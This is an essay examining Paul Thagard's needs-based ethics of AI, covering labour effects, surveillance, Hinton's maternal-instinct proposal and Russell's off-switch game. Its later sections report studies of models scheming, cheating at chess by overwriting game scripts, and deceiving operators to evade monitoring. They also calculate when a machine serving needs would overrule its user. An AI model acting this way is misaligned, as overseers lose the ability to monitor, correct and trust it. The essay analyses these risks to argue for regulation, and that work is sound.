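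Evidence from 2025 on job losses is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. They found no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. The results are compatible, since a steep fall among young workers can have little effect on the average for all workers. Both studies use data from before the much more capable AI agents of 2026, so neither is a good guide to what those agents will do.

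The American finding should worry Thagard more than the number of jobs alone would, because people become competent in their first jobs. A firm that stops hiring beginners removes the stage at which they learn.

The benefits of AI are uncertain as well. Given the results for customer support, the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives is too sweeping when it calls the productivity gains from AI tools unproven, but individual gains don't always carry through to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

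### Privacy

Privacy is not one of Thagard's three psychological needs, so its importance has to come from something else. In *Bots and Beasts*, he connects it with freedom. The 2026 draft lists AI's effect on power, "in relation to surveillance and control", among the questions for political philosophy.

Privacy supports autonomy. Someone who knows that her employer reads her messages will write different ones, and someone who thinks the police record who attends a meeting may stay at home. Their choices are then no longer fully their own. Thagard does not develop a link between privacy and relatedness, but his theory allows one. Friends confide in each other because they can choose who hears what, and it is difficult to be close to anyone if others can hear every conversation. Privacy can also protect physical safety, as when a woman hides her address from a violent former husband.

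The wrongness of secret surveillance is harder to explain in terms of needs. A person who never learns that an agency has copied her messages feels as free as before, and her friendships do not change. If the agency also never uses the copies, it is difficult to name a need it has frustrated. Thagard could reply that the copies put her at risk, because a later government or a thief might use them. He could also appeal to autonomy as a value, which requires others to respect her choices whether or not she notices. The reply about risk fits his consequentialism better, but then whether the surveillance is wrong depends on how likely misuse is.

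A defender of privacy as a right can answer more simply that the agency wronged her when it copied the messages. On the strictest version of this view, which follows Ronald Dworkin's description of rights as "trumps", a benefit to other people cannot justify the intrusion. The law is usually less strict. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, permits interference with private life that has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security. In practice, judges also consider benefits, but they put the burden of proof on the government.

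A current American dispute shows where the two approaches differ. The AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to QOSHE's *The Clash Over the Use of AI in Military Decision-Making*, the Pentagon argues that military AI should have to follow only US law, not a private company's ethics, although very few laws cover the subject.

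A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Neither ruling settles whether mass surveillance would be right.

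On the strict view of rights, mass surveillance would be wrong however many attacks it prevented, because nearly all the people watched have done nothing to justify it. On Thagard's theory, whether it is wrong depends partly on how well it works. Suppose an AI system screens 250 million adults for 1,000 people who are planning attacks. It detects 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 990 plotters and about 250,000 innocent people, so only about one suspect in 250 would be a plotter. Investigations, lost jobs and broken friendships would frustrate the needs of many innocent people, and the agency might not find the plotters among so many names in time.

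If the error rate fell to one in a million, the system would flag only about 250 innocent people, and most of this objection would disappear, though the rights-based objection would be unchanged. The system would still affect everyone who knew they were being watched, and a government could still use it against its opponents. These are strong reasons against mass surveillance, and Thagard's worry about AI in the hands of bad leaders suggests that he would give the second a lot of weight. But both are predictions about people and governments, which a defender of the programme can dispute.

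Thagard's approach is more demanding in other respects. He would not accept "lawful use" as a sufficient standard, because he judges laws themselves by whether they serve people's needs. He would also have reason to find Anthropic's condition on surveillance too narrow. It protected only Americans, and people in other countries have the same needs for autonomy and relatedness.

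## Keeping AI under human control

In *Bots and Beasts*, Thagard rated the leading AI systems low on their use of images, concepts, rules, analogies and language, and on emotion, intentional action and consciousness. He concluded that filling these gaps would probably take centuries.

Thagard saw "no immediate prospects" for artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, so he thought readers could calm their fears of a "robot apocalypse". He still thought it worth looking for ways of "handicapping" AI to stop it from usurping humans, and suggested limiting its causal understanding, emotions and creativity. In the meantime, he wanted close monitoring to make sure that AI satisfied human needs, including checks for biased inferences that increase inequality.

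### The forecast and what depended on it

Thagard withdrew the forecast after ChatGPT appeared. In the 2026 draft, he points out that nobody can match the new models at everything they do, including passing the American medical and bar exams and translating between English and a hundred other languages.

Thagard also ran his own tests. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues had found that an earlier Google model failed a task that small children can do. The task is to work out which objects are "blickets" from whether they set off a machine, ignoring their shape and colour. Thagard gave ChatGPT the task with the objects renamed "goobles" so that it could not look up the answer, and it solved the problem immediately.

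This result undermines one of his recommendations. He proposed limiting AI's causal understanding, but by his account the models now have a good deal of it. He also credits ChatGPT with forming creative hypotheses. He thinks current models still lack emotions, though not because developers followed his advice. Limiting causal understanding and creativity now would weaken products that hundreds of millions of people use every week, partly because of those abilities.

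Thagard's reassurance about a robot apocalypse and his advice to postpone the question of whether machines deserve moral standing also depended on the forecast. The ban on killer robots, the checks for bias and the slogan "need not greed" did not depend on it, because a system far less capable than a person can kill someone or unfairly refuse a loan.

### Neither doomer nor boomer

In the draft, Thagard sides with neither the "doomers", who think AI is bound to wipe people out, nor the "boomers", who expect its benefits to far outweigh its harms. He expects large benefits in areas such as medicine and education. He calls human extinction and enslavement by machines "far-fetched" but finds other catastrophes more plausible, such as environmental damage from AI's energy use or a nuclear war started by an AI model's miscalculation.

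Some prominent researchers think extinction is much more likely. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop the neural networks behind today's AI, put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent (Rogelberg 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). David Krueger, who helped to establish the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, told Mattila that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course (*Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*).

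Thagard gives no probability of human extinction in the draft's opening chapters. With about eight billion people alive, even a one-in-a-thousand chance would amount to eight million expected deaths, so a consequentialist could think extinction very unlikely and still make preventing it a priority. Some philosophers would add the loss of all the future generations who would never live. Thagard would find that loss harder to count, since people who never exist have no needs, but the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough for precautions.

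Thagard sounds more worried in parts of the draft than the word "far-fetched" suggests. He fears that "tech oligarchs" will hand the world to superintelligent machines that cannot care about people. He cites research in which models deceived their operators to evade monitoring, and he lists losing control of AI among the risks that call for regulation. He also asks whether models from rival companies might one day conspire against humans.

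Thagard has little faith in voluntary restraint. In March 2023, more than 33,000 people, including many AI experts, signed an open letter demanding a pause of at least six months in training powerful systems. The companies did not slow down, which Thagard blames on a few leaders' greed for power and money. He concludes that regulations to keep AI in the service of human needs are "urgently required".

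According to the publisher's description, Thagard's *Boom or Doom?* (2027) will offer a new theory of government regulation and evaluate the most plausible ways humans could become subordinate or extinct. The draft's contents list includes sections on justifying the state, justifying regulations and proposed regulations. In the opening chapter, Thagard contrasts libertarians, who would leave companies alone, with socialists, who would give governments full control, and notes many possible positions in between. He does not say there which rules he favours.

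### Hinton's maternal instincts

Hinton has proposed a different way to keep people safe, in which companies would give AI "maternal instincts". At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control. He does not expect people to dominate machines more intelligent than they are. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He thinks most machines with maternal instincts would not want to remove them, because they would not want people to die.

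Thagard finds the proposal implausible. He argues that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, according to Boran (2026) in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*. For example, the hormone oxytocin, released during childbirth and breastfeeding, helps a mother bond with her baby. Thagard relies on governments to control AI instead.

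Boran also calls the metaphor sexist, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women. Speaking of parental instincts instead would answer part of that objection without changing Hinton's argument.

The cognitive scientist Harry Haladjian and the philosopher Carlos Montemayor agree with Thagard but think his explanation is incomplete. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* reports them as saying that the issue is "not merely the biochemical substrate of emotions". They think real care also requires a relationship between beings who can both feel. They describe simulated emotion as strategic, meaning that it serves a further purpose, whereas a mother's care does not depend on what she gets in return.

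Their addition matters because engineers might one day overcome a purely biochemical obstacle. In *Artificial consciousness and the consciousness-attention dissociation*, Haladjian and Montemayor (2016) mention research on logic gates made with enzymes, which could lead to biological microprocessors. They argue that simulated intelligence may be real intelligence, because intelligence is basically computation. They don't think the same is true of emotion, because it requires conscious feeling. In humans, basic forms of attention, such as tracking a moving object, can work without consciousness. A machine could therefore become very good at selecting and using information without feeling anything.

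Thagard needs a distinction between knowing and caring because he argues in the draft that ChatGPT has knowledge and some understanding, even though its internal workings differ greatly from a brain's. If knowing does not require a brain's mechanisms, a critic could ask why caring does. The answer Haladjian and Montemayor suggest is that knowing depends on what a system can do with information, while caring depends partly on what it feels.

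### Whether safe behaviour requires caring

Even if machines cannot care about people, a system that reliably avoided frustrating people's vital needs would be safe. Haladjian and Montemayor themselves accept that engineers may be able to program ethical rules such as "do not deceive". Hinton's point about machines keeping their instincts does not require feelings either. Any system whose goal is to protect people has a reason to keep that goal, since giving it up would put people at risk.

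*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* distinguishes recognising another person's emotions from sharing them, and both from being concerned for that person's welfare and ready to help. According to the paper, AI will probably do well at recognition, but current systems neither share emotions nor feel concern. Readiness to help and a firm disposition not to harm matter most for safety, and a machine could conceivably have both without the feelings.

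Whether the feelings matter also depends on what people want from the machine. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, a standard that AI could plausibly meet. *Why care resists coding* objects that simulations can reproduce the surface of empathy without its "moral footing". That objection matters more to a dying patient who wants someone to care about her than to a person who only wants a powerful system not to hurt her. Safety neither requires caring feelings nor follows from them, since a surgeon who feels nothing for his patients can operate safely and a loving parent can give a child the wrong medicine.

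One practical advantage of feelings is that a mother who loves her child usually protects it even when nobody is watching and she would gain by not doing so. Boran observes that simulated caring does not guarantee how a machine will behave when its incentives change. Tests may not show how it would behave, because a model might behave well only when it suspects it is being tested.

Thagard may well be right that computers cannot have maternal instincts, but regulation does not do what Hinton hoped those instincts would do. A law can require a company to build a safe system without specifying how its engineers should do it. The two proposals are also compatible, since Hinton himself wants more regulation and has urged the public to pressure governments because the big companies are lobbying for less.

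### Needs or preferences

Even if engineers could give a machine a stable goal, they would still have to choose the goal. In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) proposes a machine that aims only to satisfy people's preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them from what people do.

The uncertainty is meant to keep the machine under control. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell, models a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let a person decide. If *U* is the plan's value to that person, carrying it out at once is worth E[*U*], the average of *U*, and switching off is worth 0. If she allows the plan exactly when *U* is above zero, letting her decide is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

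For example, suppose a plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets her decide, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad for her. The machine therefore has a reason to let her keep control of the off switch.

This argument is weaker if the machine aims to satisfy needs rather than preferences. People usually know what they prefer, but they can be wrong about what they need. For example, a patient may never have heard of the drug that would cure her. If the user in the example misjudges the plan with probability *e*, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10*e*. If she is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, this value falls below 2, and a machine that aims to satisfy her needs does better by ignoring her.

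Thagard's theory can reduce this danger, because autonomy is one of the needs the machine would have to count. Suppose that acting without her consent frustrates her autonomy, and that this counts as a loss of 3 on the same scale. The value of acting at once then falls from 2 to −1. Letting her decide is worth 1 even if her judgement is no better than chance, so the machine asks her. If the loss were only 0.5, acting at once would be worth 1.5, and the machine would go ahead without her. Thagard's theory does not specify the size of this loss, and whoever sets it decides how often the machine overrules people.

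Preferences have serious problems of their own. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that preferences leave out much of what people value, and that people may have values they cannot rank on a single scale. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards that suit their social roles, such as assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Preferences also change with circumstances. People who have gone without something for years may stop wanting it, and a machine could satisfy its users more easily by changing what they want.

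Thagard worries that people who try to overcome loneliness by talking to AI "girlfriends" move further from human contact, and so from meeting their need for relatedness. An app designed to follow its user's immediate wishes will talk to him for as long as he likes, while one designed to meet his needs would have to take into account whether the conversations are replacing his friends. Russell can reach much the same result, because he is concerned with people's preferences about how their whole lives go, and most lonely people want friends. The two approaches still differ when someone prefers the app after careful thought.

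Needs also cannot guide everything an assistant does. A request for a limerick rarely involves a vital need, so the assistant should write what the user asks for. A more workable design would have the assistant follow users' preferences in ordinary matters and use needs to limit what it may do to users and others. Thagard's theory is compatible with this design, though he does not propose it in the draft's opening chapters.

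### Who decides what people need

Any appeal to needs can be criticized as paternalistic, that is, as restricting people's choices for their own good. Hinton's metaphor illustrates this worry, since a mother overrules her baby when she knows better. Boran reports that Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer scientist and a friend of Hinton's, rejected his framing and called for AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency".

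Thagard wants psychological research to establish what people need. But findings about people in general do not determine whether a particular man should spend this evening with a chatbot, so someone has to decide how to apply them. A company might conclude that its customers need its product, or a government might decide that citizens need protection from its critics. Thagard distrusts greedy companies and evil leaders, so he has good reason to want the people affected to take part in these decisions, as other theorists of need recommend.

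Much of the regulation Thagard calls for would not be paternalistic. A law that stops a company from releasing a dangerous system protects other people from the company, as food safety laws do. The charge of paternalism applies more strongly to a law that bans AI companions for adults who want them. A milder law could forbid the apps to discourage users from seeing their friends. Under Thagard's theory, the milder law is better if it protects relatedness nearly as well, because it harms autonomy less.

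Counting autonomy as a need does not fully solve the problem. A persuasive enough machine could steer people towards whatever it calculated they needed while they still felt that their choices were their own. To object, Thagard would have to appeal to autonomy as a value rather than as a need.

### Regulating agents that evade monitoring

Evidence that AI models misbehave strengthens Thagard's case for regulation but also shows how difficult regulation will be. Rogelberg mentions one study that found AI capable of "scheming", or pursuing goals that conflict with people's, and another in which AI systems cheated at chess by overwriting the game's scripts or consulting a separate chess program. The research on deception that Thagard cites in the draft is more worrying for regulators, because it suggests that models can evade the monitoring meant to catch them.

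In 2021, Thagard recommended close monitoring, which fails if the system can deceive the people monitoring it. Penalties give a company a reason to prevent such deception, but they cannot make the company understand a system it cannot explain. Regulators would also need prompt incident reports, access for outside inspectors, and monitoring that the AI agents cannot change.

Thagard's idea of handicapping AI could be useful in a different form. It is probably too late to limit what AI models understand, but companies can still restrict what the models can access, for instance by withholding passwords, payment details and control over the models' own safeguards. Such limits can fail, but they preserve the abilities that make the models useful in medicine and research.
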